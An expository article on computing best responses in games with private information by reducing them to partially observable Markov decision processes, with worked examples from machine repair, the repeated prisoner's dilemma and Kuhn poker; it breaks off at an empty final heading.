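# Best responses in games with private information as partially observable Markov decision processes

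## Hidden types, best responses and decisions under partial observation

In a game with private information, some players know things that matter to the outcome and that the others cannot see. For example, a card player knows her own hand, and a bidder at an auction knows how much he would pay. Game theory mostly studies what such players do when they all reason about one another. The problem is narrower when the strategies of all players but one are given. The remaining player still cannot see the others' private information and can learn about it only from how play goes, but she now faces a decision problem rather than a game. The standard model for this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the player's actions affect a state that she observes only through signals.

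### Types

The usual treatment of private information goes back to John Harsanyi. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), he identified the obstacle as an infinite regress of beliefs. Suppose two sellers compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. The first seller's price depends on what she believes about the second seller's costs, what she thinks he believes about hers, what she thinks he thinks she believes about his, and so on without end. Each level after the first is a probability distribution over the distributions at the level below.

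Harsanyi replaced the regress with a lottery in which chance draws a *type* for every player before play begins, using a joint probability distribution that all the players know. Each player then sees only her own type. A type, written θ, represents what a player privately knows. For the sellers, that means their costs, their financial resources and how much each has found out about the other. The game with the lottery has complete information in Harsanyi's sense because everyone knows its rules, including the odds. Each player sees only part of chance's move, but game theorists already knew how to handle hidden moves.

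The joint distribution determines what a seller with given costs believes about her rival's costs and about his beliefs. Suppose each seller's costs are low or high, and the lottery gives probability 0.4 to both being low, 0.4 to both being high and 0.1 to each of the two mixed cases. A seller who learns that her own costs are low then assigns probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 to her rival's costs also being low. Her rival can work out that she would believe this if her costs were low, and she can work out that he can, so the higher levels of belief don't have to be specified separately.

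The lottery may be real, as when someone deals cards, or only a way to represent ignorance, as with the sellers' costs. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, stresses that the two situations differ in interpretation, although the same mathematics can represent both. The main version of Harsanyi's construction also assumes that all the players' beliefs derive from one common distribution. A player who only wants to do well against given strategies does not need this assumption, because she can use her own probabilities for the others' types, whether or not the others would agree with them.

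A player's type can describe more than costs or cards. Harsanyi represented uncertainty about which strategies an opponent has available as uncertainty about payoffs, by giving each unavailable strategy a payoff so low that the opponent would never choose it. The type may also be the opponent's strategy, when a player knows which rules her opponent might be following but not which one the opponent is using.

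### Strategies and best responses

A player can act only on what she has seen. *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP* (2024) accordingly defines a pure strategy as a map from a player's own history of actions and observations to an action; a more general strategy may give a lottery over actions instead. Write πᵢ for the strategy of player i, π₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone else, and Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for player i's expected payoff, averaged over types and any other chance events. Then πᵢ is a *best response* to π₋ᵢ if

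Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every strategy πᵢ′ open to player i.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the rest. For a game with types, a Nash equilibrium of the version that includes the lottery over types gives what Harsanyi called a Bayesian equilibrium.

Equilibrium is circular because each player's strategy must be a best response to the others. Computing a best response for player i avoids this circularity because the opponents' strategies, π₋ᵢ, are held fixed. Each opponent's move is then a chance event whose probabilities depend on the opponent's type, what the opponent has seen and what player i has done, so the calculation treats the opponents as part of the environment. Conversely, *Equivalence of Games with Probabilistic Uncertainty and Partial-observation Games* (2012) defines a POMDP as a two-player game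 of partial observation in which the second player has only one action.

The opponent's rule has to be fixed, but the actions it produces can vary a good deal. A seller who always matches the lowest price she saw last week has a fixed strategy, yet her prices respond to her rival's, so a rival who wants to do well against her has to think several weeks ahead. The assumption rules out an opponent who notices that someone is exploiting the rule and changes it, unless the original rule included that change.

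Once the other players' strategies are fixed, the kind of decision problem a player faces depends on what that player can observe. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) studies a two-player game in which only one player observes the state. Finding a best response is a fully observed decision problem for that player and a POMDP for the other. *An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden* (2023) proves that, in a class of dynamic games with asymmetric information and hidden actions, an agent's best-response problem is a POMDP when the other agents play known strategies of a certain form.

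### Markov decision processes, with and without a visible state

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) has four ingredients, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out as follows:

- a set S of states;
- a set A of actions;
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- payoffs R(s, a), the expected immediate payoff of action a in state s.

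"Markov" means that the next state and the payoff depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. The decision-maker always sees the present state in an MDP, but in a POMDP receives only a signal from a given set. The *observation model* O(s′, a, o) is the probability of receiving signal o when action a has led to state s′.

Machine maintenance is a long-standing example of decisions under partial observation. In Georgia Tech's version, the *Machine Repair Example*, a machine starts in good order and may break down during any period of operation. At the start of each period the owner, who does not know the machine's exact condition, may order a repair that is certain to restore it. The states are "sound" and "broken", and one natural signal is the quality of the machine's output.

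Suppose the owner believes the machine is sound with probability 0.7. A day's run earns 10 on a sound machine and loses 20 in spoilt material on a broken one. Running at once therefore has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. A repair costs 8 and guarantees a sound machine for the day, so repairing and then running brings in 2. The owner can also pay 1 for an inspection that reveals the machine's condition. She then runs a sound machine, for a net 9, or repairs a broken one and runs it, for a net 1. Her expected payoff is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6, so inspection is the best of the three options. But an owner who treats the most likely condition as certain will never inspect, because an inspection has no value to someone who already knows the condition.

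Kaelbling and colleagues point out that acting on the most probable state is not enough, because a good decision has to account for how uncertain one is. They also note that a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that yield information. Running the machine does both, as does a move in a game that a player makes partly to see how her opponent will respond.

When a POMDP comes from a game, the hidden state contains the opponents' types and whatever their strategies carry over from earlier rounds, and the signals are the opponents' moves that the player sees. A *policy*, the POMDP term for a strategy, gives an action or a lottery over actions after every history of actions and signals. Histories grow without limit, but the player can replace them with her *belief* b, the probability distribution over the hidden state given everything she has seen and done.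 A policy is *stationary* if it depends only on the current state, here the belief and anything visible, and not on the date.

### Three ways of adding up payoffs

Let r₀, r₁, r₂, … be the payoffs of successive rounds. The *discounted* payoff is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting can express impatience, but Kaelbling and colleagues mention that the discounted payoff also equals the expected undiscounted sum when play stops after each round with probability 1 − γ. The *total* payoff is the expected value of r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …. The *long-run average* payoff is the limit, as T grows, of the expected average over the first T rounds. Since that average may not converge, theorists then use its upper or lower limit. *On Pioneering Works of Albert Shiryaev on Markov Decision Processes* (Feinberg, 2025) uses the upper limit for costs.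 The counterpart for payoffs is the lower limit, which is likewise the less favourable value.

| Payoffs received | Discounted, γ = 0.99 | Total | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, once, in round 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, once, in round 100 | 0.37 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 in every round from round 0 | 100 | infinite | 1 |
| 1 in every round from round 100 | 36.6 | infinite | 1 |

Only discounting makes a payoff worth less the later it comes. Under the total criterion, a payoff is worth the same whenever it comes, and under the average criterion, a hundred wasted rounds don't change the long-run average. The total may also be infinite, or fail to exist when gains and losses alternate forever, so it suits problems in which payoffs eventually stop. Discounted and total payoffs have been the most popular choices in artificial intelligence, according to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), although several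 researchers have argued that the average is the better model for planning.

### A best value without a best policy

The value of a decision problem is the supremum of the payoffs its policies can achieve, meaning the smallest number that no policy's payoff exceeds. A maximum is a supremum that some policy attains. If a player may name any number below 1 and receives the number she names, the supremum is 1 but there is no maximum, because for any number she names, there is a larger one still below 1. She therefore has no optimal choice, but for every ε > 0 she has an *ε-optimal* one, meaning a choice that comes within ε of the value, such as 1 − ε.

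If the policies' payoffs are bounded, their supremum against given opposing strategies exists, but there may be no policy that attains it, in which case the player has no best response. If a player has no best response to some combination of opposing strategies, no equilibrium can contain that combination.

This difficulty could not arise with finitely many policies, but a game without a last round has infinitely many, even if each round offers only two actions. Feinberg recounts that an MDP with finitely many states and actions has a stationary optimal policy without randomisation under both the discounted and the average criterion. Feinberg also cites examples by Bather, by Chitashvili and by Dynkin and Yushkevich in which no policy is optimal for the long-run average, although there are finitely many states and the costs and transition probabilities vary continuously over a compact set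 of actions (on the real line, a closed and bounded one). When information is hidden and beliefs serve as states, even two possible types of opponent give infinitely many states, because the probability a player assigns to one type can be any number from 0 to 1. A theorem about finitely many states then no longer applies directly.

### From control theory to planning

The mathematics of deciding under partial observation developed in the same years as Harsanyi's theory of types, but in a different field. Albert Shiryaev showed how to turn a control problem with incomplete observations into a fully observed one whose states are probability distributions. He did this in papers for conferences at Liblice in 1962 and in Prague in 1965, published in 1964 and 1967. Feinberg also credits Aoki, Åström and Dynkin with describing this reduction, and *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov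 Decision Processes* (2015) names Stratonovich as another pioneer. Karl Johan Åström's work appeared first as an IBM Nordic Laboratory technical paper in 1964 and then in a mathematics journal, as *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). Harsanyi presented the first version of his own paper at a game theory conference in Princeton in April 1965.

Operations researchers took the model up next. Sondik showed that with a fixed number of rounds the optimal value is a piecewise linear function of the belief, so a finite list of numbers describes it exactly. Smallwood and Sondik followed with a journal article, *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973), which used machine maintenance as its example. When the wear on a machine is visible, fairly mild conditions guarantee that the best policy is to repair once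 wear passes a threshold. Monahan, in a 1982 survey, found such results much harder to obtain when the wear is hidden. The model reached artificial intelligence in the 1990s, when Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman applied it to planning problems in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1994). They judged the existing algorithms highly inefficient and offered a faster one. Their longer 1998 paper opens with a robot that is lost in an office building, almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor.

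A player facing given strategies has three questions to settle in each game: whether an optimal policy exists or only policies that come ever closer to the value, whether an optimal policy can be stationary, and whether it can be computed. With a known deadline, a policy usually has to depend on the round, since the last round calls for different conduct from the first, whereas under discounting without a deadline the future looks the same from every round. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) reduces finding a best response, against opponents who pick their strategies at random from a known list, to solving an infinite-horizon POMDP. Solving such POMDPs optimally is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every case, even where an optimal policy exists.

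## Turning the best-response problem into a decision problem over beliefs

A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows what is needed to write a best-response problem as a POMDP. Two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect in each of infinitely many rounds. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. One player knows that her opponent follows one of two rules. With probability p he plays *grim trigger*, which means he cooperates until she first defects and then defects in every later round. With probability 1 − p he defects in every round. She has to decide whether to risk cooperating in the first round.

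### The hidden state and the signals

The opponent's type is the rule he follows. In general, the hidden state s includes the opponents' types, their memories and the state of the game itself, such as the order of the undealt cards. Memories are included because a grim-trigger player's next move, for example, depends on whether the best-responding player has ever defected, as well as on his type. A memory may hold a few past moves, a running count or the opponent's own beliefs.

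Once s and the player's action a are given, the earlier history must make no difference to the probabilities of what follows.

Write σ(c | s) for the probability that the opponents make the moves c in state s. Their fixed strategies supply these numbers. Let g(s′, o | s, a, c) be the probability that the next state is s′ and the player receives signal o when she does a and they do c. The rules of the game supply g, together with the way the opponents' memories work. If r is her payoff in the game, her decision problem has

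P(s′, o | s, a) = Σ_c σ(c | s) g(s′, o | s, a, c),

R(s, a) = Σ_c σ(c | s) r(s, a, c).

P combines the transition probabilities and the observation model. One can also write them separately, as T(s, a, s′) and O(s′, a, o), if the new state includes the moves the opponents have just made.

A player's best response requires a larger state when her opponent also tracks beliefs. *Best Response Convergence for Zero-sum Stochastic Dynamic Games* (2025) studies games with linear dynamics in which both players observe the state with noise. If player 1 does nothing, player 2's best response is to estimate the state from his measurements and act on the estimate. If player 2 then keeps to that strategy, player 1's best response has to estimate both the state and player 2's estimate of it. The belief state keeps growing as the players take turns best-responding. In *Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum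 Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information* (2026), player 1's belief state at the k-th turn consists of (2k − 1)n numbers, where n is the number of variables in the original state. It is still finite at each turn because she is responding to a fixed strategy, not to an opponent who reasons about her in return. This holds even if the opponent's belief rests on a wrong guess about her strategy, because the guess is part of his fixed strategy and does not change when she changes hers.

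The signal o includes everything the player observes, which may include her payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, she can infer from a payoff of 3 that the opponent cooperated, even if she never sees his move. But not every player learns her payoffs during the game. In the model used in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis, 2024), a player observes her payoff only if it is part of the new information she receives that round. Omitting an observed payoff from o discards evidence, while including an unobserved one would produce a policy she cannot carry out.

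### Updating the belief

Suppose the player's belief is b, she takes action a and she receives signal o. The probability of that signal was

Pr(o | b, a) = Σ_s Σ_s′ b(s) P(s′, o | s, a),

and by Bayes' rule her new belief, which we can write τ(b, a, o), gives each state s′ the probability

b′(s′) = Σ_s b(s) P(s′, o | s, a) / Pr(o | b, a).

The formula is simpler when only the opponent's type is hidden and she sees his moves. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) treats this case, with each opponent following one of a known list of rules. The new probability of a type is then proportional to its old probability times the chance that an opponent of that type would have made the observed move. Suppose one type cooperates with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.3, and she at first thinks them equally likely. If he cooperates once, the first type's probability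 rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, and if he cooperates again, it rises to 0.9. If he had defected in the first round instead, that probability would have fallen to 0.125.

The player's own strategy does not appear in Bayes' rule. To see why, consider the joint probability of a sequence of hidden states s₀, s₁, …, s_t and the history h that she has seen. It equals b₀(s₀) multiplied, for each round k, by

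π(a_k | h_k) P(s_{k+1}, o_{k+1} | s_k, a_k),

where π(a_k | h_k) is the probability with which her strategy chose the action she took. That factor depends only on what she had seen, so it is the same for every sequence of hidden states and cancels when she divides by the total probability of h. What she believes depends on what she did, but not on what she would have done after other histories. *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information* (2018) calls this the policy-independence of beliefs and explains that it generally fails when several agents' strategies are open at once, because each agent's belief then depends on how the others have chosen their actions. In a best-response problem the others' strategies are fixed, so the property holds.

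Bayes' rule does not define the next belief when Pr(o | b, a) = 0. If the player's opponents follow one of the strategies she considers possible, she never receives such a signal, so the belief she would adopt after it has no effect on her expected payoff. The choice of that belief matters a good deal in equilibrium theory. The second part of *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information* deals with players who may depart from the strategies that others expect. A player who receives a signal she had assigned probability zero must then revise her view of how the others have played so far, and different revision rules give different equilibrium concepts.

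### Why the belief is enough

The *belief MDP* is the decision problem in which the state is b. Action a has the expected payoff ρ(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) R(s, a), and with probability Pr(o | b, a) the next state is τ(b, a, o). The player always knows her own belief, so nothing in this problem is hidden. Its *Bellman equation* says that the value of a belief equals the best available sum of the present payoff and the discounted value of the belief that follows:

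V(b) = max_a { ρ(b, a) + γ Σ_o Pr(o | b, a) V(τ(b, a, o)) }.

We now show by induction that a player who reacts only to b can do as well as one who uses her whole history. Let W_n(h) be the most she can expect to earn over n further rounds after history h. With no rounds left, W_0(h) = 0 for every h. Suppose that W_n depends on the history only through the belief. With n + 1 rounds left, she chooses a to maximise the expected payoff of the present round plus γ times the expected value of W_n after the next signal. The expected payoff is ρ(b, a), the probability of each signal is Pr(o | b, a) and the next belief is τ(b, a, o). All three depend on h only through b, so W_{n+1} does too. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore have the same value for any number of remaining rounds, and the same actions are best after both. With infinitely many rounds and payoffs of at most M in absolute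 value, the rounds after the first n contribute at most γⁿM/(1 − γ) in absolute value. This bound tends to zero as n grows, so the same result holds for infinitely many rounds.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the result as a theorem and credits it to Åström's 1965 paper.

The proof used only three facts about the belief: she can update it from one round to the next, it determines the probabilities of her next belief, and it determines her expected payoff. Any other summary of the history with these properties would also work. Control theorists call such a summary an *information state*, and it may be much smaller than the full belief. Tang and colleagues define it for a player whose opponents' strategies are given, and point out that a summary sufficient against one set of strategies may fail against another. For instance, remembering whether she has ever defected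 is enough against a known grim-trigger player, but not against an opponent who copies her last move.

### Why an optimal policy exists

Suppose now that there are finitely many states, actions and signals and that γ is below 1. For any bounded function V on beliefs, let FV be the function obtained by putting V into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The distance ‖V − W‖ between two such functions is the supremum of |V(b) − W(b)| over all beliefs b.

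If W replaces V on the right-hand side, the expression in braces changes by at most γ‖V − W‖ for each action, since the probabilities of the signals add up to 1. When no number in a finite list changes by more than a certain amount, the largest number in the list doesn't either. Therefore

‖FV − FW‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖.

An operation that shrinks all distances by a factor below 1 is a *contraction*. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction on the bounded functions has exactly one fixed point, and applying the contraction repeatedly to any bounded function converges to that fixed point. So the Bellman equation has exactly one bounded solution, V*. In the prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9, V* lies between 0 and 50. If we start from the zero function, the error after n steps is at most 50 × 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 0.01 at n = 81.

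Because there are finitely many actions, at least one attains the maximum at each belief. Let μ be the deterministic, stationary policy that always takes such an action, breaking ties by a fixed rule. Applying the Bellman equation n times shows that V*(b) equals the expected discounted payoff of μ over the first n rounds plus γⁿ times the expected value of V* at the belief reached by then. The second term vanishes as n grows, so the expected discounted payoff of μ is exactly V*(b). Any other policy's action in each round may fall short of the maximum, so the same calculation shows that its payoff is at most V*(b). This covers policies that depend on the whole history and policies that randomise, since the payoff of a lottery over actions is an average and cannot exceed the payoff of the best action in it.

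*Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) cites the same result from a 2016 book by Krishnamurthy. In *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, Kara and Yüksel construct the belief MDP for much more general spaces of states, actions and signals. Existence in these spaces also requires continuity conditions.

### Opponents who remember everything

An opponent's strategy may depend on the whole history of play in a way that no finite memory can reproduce. The hidden state then has infinitely many possible values. A best response still exists under discounting, and the proof uses the player's own history as the state.

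The player's possible histories form a tree that branches at every action and every signal. Since there are finitely many actions and signals, the tree has finitely many histories at each depth. At a history h, the prior and the opponents' strategies determine the expected payoff of each action and the probability of each signal that may follow. The histories are therefore the states of a fully observed MDP. The contraction argument applies as before, and at every history one of the finitely many actions attains the maximum. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* sets up an MDP of this kind for games in which every player sees all the moves. For games with private information, *Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2019) also uses a history as the state when it derives one side's best response to an arbitrary strategy of the other.

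The resulting optimal policy is only trivially stationary, because no history occurs twice. It may specify a different action at each node of an infinite tree. The argument shows that a best response exists, but not whether anyone could write it down or compute it.

A more direct proof shows where discounting is needed. Take a sequence of deterministic policies whose payoffs approach the value. There are finitely many actions, so infinitely many of these policies start with the same one. Among those, infinitely many also agree on what to do after each possible first signal, and so on, round after round. The choices they agree on define a complete policy. For any n, this policy coincides over its first n rounds with policies in the sequence whose payoffs are arbitrarily close to the value. If each round's payoff lies between −M and M, the total payoffs of two policies that coincide for n rounds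 differ by at most 2Mγⁿ/(1 − γ). This bound tends to 0 as n grows, so the new policy attains the value. Without discounting, the last step fails, because a policy can coincide with near-optimal policies for any finite number of rounds and still fall short of the value.

### Grim trigger or constant defection

In the prisoner's dilemma, the hidden state needs only two values. A grim-trigger opponent behaves like a constant defector once she has defected, so one state, "hostile", covers both. The other state, "friendly", is a grim-trigger opponent she has not yet defected against. Let b be the probability that the opponent is friendly, which starts at p.

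If she cooperates, his move reveals the state, and b becomes 1 or 0. If she defects, b becomes 0 whichever type he was, because a friendly opponent turns hostile. Her best response to a hostile opponent is to defect forever, so V(0) = 1/(1 − γ). Against a friendly one she can cooperate forever and earn 3/(1 − γ), or defect and earn 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, or γ ≥ 1/2. If γ is below 1/2, she defects immediately for any p.

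For γ above 1/2, V(1) = 3/(1 − γ), and in the first round her two actions are worth

cooperate: 3p + γ[p · 3/(1 − γ) + (1 − p) · 1/(1 − γ)],

defect: 5p + (1 − p) + γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both by 1 − γ and collecting terms, she should cooperate if p(3γ − 1) ≥ 1 − γ, or

p ≥ (1 − γ)/(3γ − 1).

| Discount factor γ | Lowest p at which cooperating first is optimal |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 |
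| 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.059 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 |

In the first round, cooperating always earns her less than defecting, 3p rather than 1 + 4p. A patient player accepts that loss even when she is fairly sure that her opponent is a constant defector, because cooperating could gain her 2 in every later round, and a first defection would permanently forfeit that gain. At γ = 0.9, a chance of about one in seventeen that her opponent is not a constant defector is enough to make cooperating worthwhile.

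If p is at or above the threshold, she cooperates in the first round and repeats the opponent's first-round action in every later round. If p is below the threshold, she always defects. Her belief can only be p, 0 or 1, although the Bellman equation covers every number between 0 and 1.

### The shape of the value

At γ = 0.9 the two actions are worth 9 + 21b and 10 + 4b, so V(b) is the larger of two straight lines, which cross at b = 1/17. The graph bends upwards at the crossing, and V is convex in general. For any plan that says what to do after each sequence of signals, the expected payoff is the sum over states s of b(s) times the plan's expected payoff when the state is s, which is linear in b. V(b) is the supremum of these expected payoffs over all such plans, and a supremum of linear functions is convex.

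Convexity means that free information cannot hurt a player who faces fixed strategies. Suppose her belief is a mixture, λb₁ + (1 − λ)b₂, and she learns which of the two beliefs is right. Her expected payoff with this information is λV(b₁) + (1 − λ)V(b₂), which by convexity is at least V(λb₁ + (1 − λ)b₂). In the example, a player who learns the opponent's type before the first round expects 30b + 10(1 − b) = 10 + 20b. At b = 0.5 that is 20, against 19.5 without the information. The difference is 0.5 because the uninformed player cooperates in the first round and has an even chance of facing a constant defector, against whom she earns 0 instead of 1. Information raises her expected payoff most at the crossing point b = 1/17, where it adds about 0.94.

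With finitely many rounds there are finitely many deterministic plans, so V is the maximum of finitely many linear functions. Smallwood and Sondik based their algorithm in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* on this piecewise linear form. With two actions and two signals, the number of plans grows quickly, from 128 for three rounds to more than two billion for five, so practical methods have to discard plans that are best at no belief. With infinitely many rounds V is still convex, but it may have infinitely many pieces. Sondik's later paper, *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*, identified a class of "finitely transient" policies whose discounted costs are piecewise linear even then.

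### Opponents with short memories, and mixtures of them

The player needs no belief when everyone sees the game state and all past moves, and the opponents' choices depend only on the present state and the last K rounds. Theorem 2 in Zhu and Lin's paper on constant-memory strategies shows that, against such opponents, some strategy with the same K-round limit is a best response, and the proof shows that it can be deterministic. The present state and the last K rounds together determine the probabilities of everything that follows, so they can serve as the states of a finite MDP. In a repeated game with two players and two actions each, K = 3 gives 85 such states, including the shorter histories at the start. If the opponents have memories of different lengths, the player needs to match only the longest.

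Grim trigger is not a K-memory strategy for any K, because a single defection affects all later play. As the paper remarks, a binary indicator is enough to simulate it. If the visible state of the game includes that indicator, grim trigger depends only on the current state, and Theorem 2 applies with K = 0.

Suppose instead that the opponent picks one of several K-memory strategies at random before play and keeps to it. The paper reduces this case to a POMDP in Theorem 7. The state consists of the game state, the last K rounds and the opponent's strategy. The player sees the first two but not the third, which never changes. A best response may now require unlimited memory. For example, suppose the player has to guess each round whether the opponent will play heads or tails, and he plays heads either with probability 0.6 every round or with probability 0.4 every round, each being equally likely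 at the outset. Her best guess is whichever side has come up more often since the beginning, and no fixed number of recent rounds is enough to determine which side that is.

When the game has several states, a random choice among strategies can give the player a different payoff from a single averaged strategy, in which the opponent draws afresh in every round with the same probabilities (Theorem 6). For example, suppose a joint venture pays her 1 per round up to and including the round in which her partner leaves, and γ = 0.9. If he is equally likely to be someone who always stays or someone who leaves at once, she expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. If he instead tosses a coin every round to decide whether to leave, she expects 1/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.8.

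By Theorem 5, the payoffs coincide when the game has one state and the opponent's strategies ignore history. In the proof, however, the player uses the same lottery over actions in every round, and the result does not extend to a player who learns from earlier rounds. Suppose she earns 1 each time she correctly guesses which side of a coin the opponent shows, and he shows either always heads or always tails, with equal probability. After one round she knows which, so at γ = 0.9 her expected discounted payoff is 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. Against an opponent who tosses a fair coin every round, it is only 5.

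The same confusion can arise in a planning method. Zhu and Lin's planning paper describes a method in which the player computes the best plan as if her present belief will never change. This takes less computation than solving the POMDP, but it ignores what she will learn from the opponents' later moves, which the paper identifies as the cause of suboptimal play. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a player assumes that an opponent she has not provoked will cooperate with probability p in every round, independently of what he did before. She then cooperates only if p ≥ 1/(4γ − 1), which is 0.385 at γ = 0.9, while the correct threshold is 0.059. At p = 0.2 she defects and earns 10.8 on average, although she would earn 13.2 by cooperating first. Revising her belief and replanning after each round would not help, because her first defection has already turned a friendly opponent hostile.

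### Opponents who act on a summary

Theorem 2 has a counterpart for games with private information. *An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions* (Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, 2023) considers games with finitely many rounds in which no agent sees the others' actions directly. Each agent receives private signals and condenses them into a summary that can be updated every round. All agents also receive common signals, which go into a public list of beliefs, one for each agent, about the state of the game and everyone's summaries. The paper proves that if all the other agents base their actions only on their own summaries and the public list, the remaining agent has a best response that uses only her own summary and the same list. This property is called closedness of best response.

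The proof follows the reduction to a POMDP whose state contains the state of the game, all the summaries and the public list. The agent therefore has an optimal policy that depends only on her belief about that state. She computes this belief by conditioning her own entry in the public list on her private summary, so she needs nothing else from her history. The list remains valid even if she plays differently from what the others expect, because her entry is calculated as though she had chosen among her actions with equal probability. By policy-independence, this gives the right belief for any strategy she uses.

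The public list is part of the state here, and a small change in it can make the value jump. In an example from the same paper, Alice knows whether a variable is 1 or −1, and Bob has to act on his belief about it. He chooses one action if he gives the value 1 a probability of at most 1/3, and the other action if he gives it more. When the variable is 1, Alice's expected payoff drops from 2 to 0 as Bob's belief passes 1/3, because he switches actions. This is consistent with the convexity of V, which concerns the player's own belief about the state.

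Closedness makes an equilibrium easier to check, because a candidate made up of such strategies needs to be tested only against deviations of the same form. It does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists. Ouyang and colleagues give a procedure that works backwards from the last round and finds one if every step has a solution, but they warn that some steps may have none. With K-memory strategies, by contrast, an equilibrium exists for every K. Tang and colleagues prove existence for private information too, provided that the rules for summarising do not depend on the strategies in use and that each player's summary is sufficient whenever the others base their actions on their own summaries.

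Information that is useless for a best response can still affect which equilibria exist. In another example from Tang and colleagues, Alice first chooses 0 or 1, and she gains that amount while Bob loses it. Bob sees her choice and then gives her 1 or −1, which doesn't affect his own payoff. Against any fixed strategy of Alice's, Bob does just as well if he forgets her choice. But if he forgets, his response can't depend on what she chose, so in equilibrium she chooses 1 and he loses 1. If he remembers, there is also an equilibrium in which he gives her 1 for choosing 0 and −1 for choosing 1, so she chooses 0 and he loses nothing.

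## Poker against an opponent whose strategy is fixed

Poker is the simplest of the cases because a hand ends after a few moves. With finitely many cards and bet sizes, a player has finitely many deterministic policies, so a best response always exists, with or without discounting. *Backward induction* finds an optimal policy by solving the last decision first and using the answer to solve the decision before it.

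Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), designed a game small enough to solve by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put an ante of 1 into the pot and draw a card. The first player then either bets 1 more or checks, which means passing without betting. If she bets, the second player can call by matching the bet, or fold and lose his ante. If she checks, he can check too or bet 1, and if he bets, she must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins, and the winner gains 1 if there was no bet and 2 if there was.

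Suppose the first player knows the second player's strategy and wants a best response to it. The second player's card is his type, and his betting strategy is the observation model. Suppose also that he avoids plain mistakes: he always bets or calls with the king, never calls with the jack, and checks with the queen if she checks. Two numbers then describe the rest of his strategy: the probability q that he calls a bet with the queen, and the probability r that he bluffs by betting with the jack after she checks.

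### Working back from the last move

Her last decision comes when she has checked and he has bet. With the jack she folds, because she would lose to either of the other cards, and with the king she calls. With the queen, the right choice depends on her belief. Before he acts, he is equally likely to hold the jack or the king. He bets the king every time and the jack with probability r, so by Bayes' rule the probability of the king is now

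b(king) = 1/(1 + r).

His bet is informative only to the extent that he bets differently with different cards. If he never bluffs, a bet makes her certain that he has the king, but if he always bluffs, her belief that he has the king stays at 1/2.

Folding loses her 1. Calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king, for an expected payoff of −2(1 − r)/(1 + r). Calling is better than folding if r is above 1/3, or equivalently if her belief in the king is below 3/4.

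A stationary policy for this game must depend on the betting so far as well as on the belief. When r = 1, his bet leaves her belief about his card the same, but it changes her available actions and puts more money at stake. Both players see the betting, so it can be part of the state.

At her first decision, a player with the jack loses 1 by checking, since she will either lose the showdown or fold. If she bluffs, he calls with the king, which costs her 2. With the queen he calls with probability q, which gives her −2q + (1 − q) = 1 − 3q. On average she earns

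½(−2) + ½(1 − 3q) = −1/2 − 3q/2,

so she should bluff if q is below 1/3.

With the queen, she earns −1/2 by betting, because he folds the jack and calls with the king. Checking earns −r if she plans to fold to a bet and −(1 − r)/2 if she plans to call. The better plan always earns at least −1/3, so she should check. With the king, she earns 1 + q/2 by betting and 1 + r/2 by checking and then calling any bet. She should therefore bet the king if he calls with the queen more often than he bluffs with the jack.

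| Second player | q | r | Her jack | Her queen, facing a bet | Her king | Her payoff per hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs, never calls with the queen | 0 | 0 | bet | fold | either | 1/6 |
| Never bluffs, always calls with the queen | 1 | 0 | check | fold | bet | 1/6 |
| Always bluffs, never calls with the queen | 0 | 1 | bet | call | check | 1/3 |
| Always bluffs, always calls with the queen | 1 | 1 | check | call | either | 1/6 |
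| Plays the equilibrium strategy | 1/3 | 1/3 | either | either | either | −1/18 |

### Where the best response jumps

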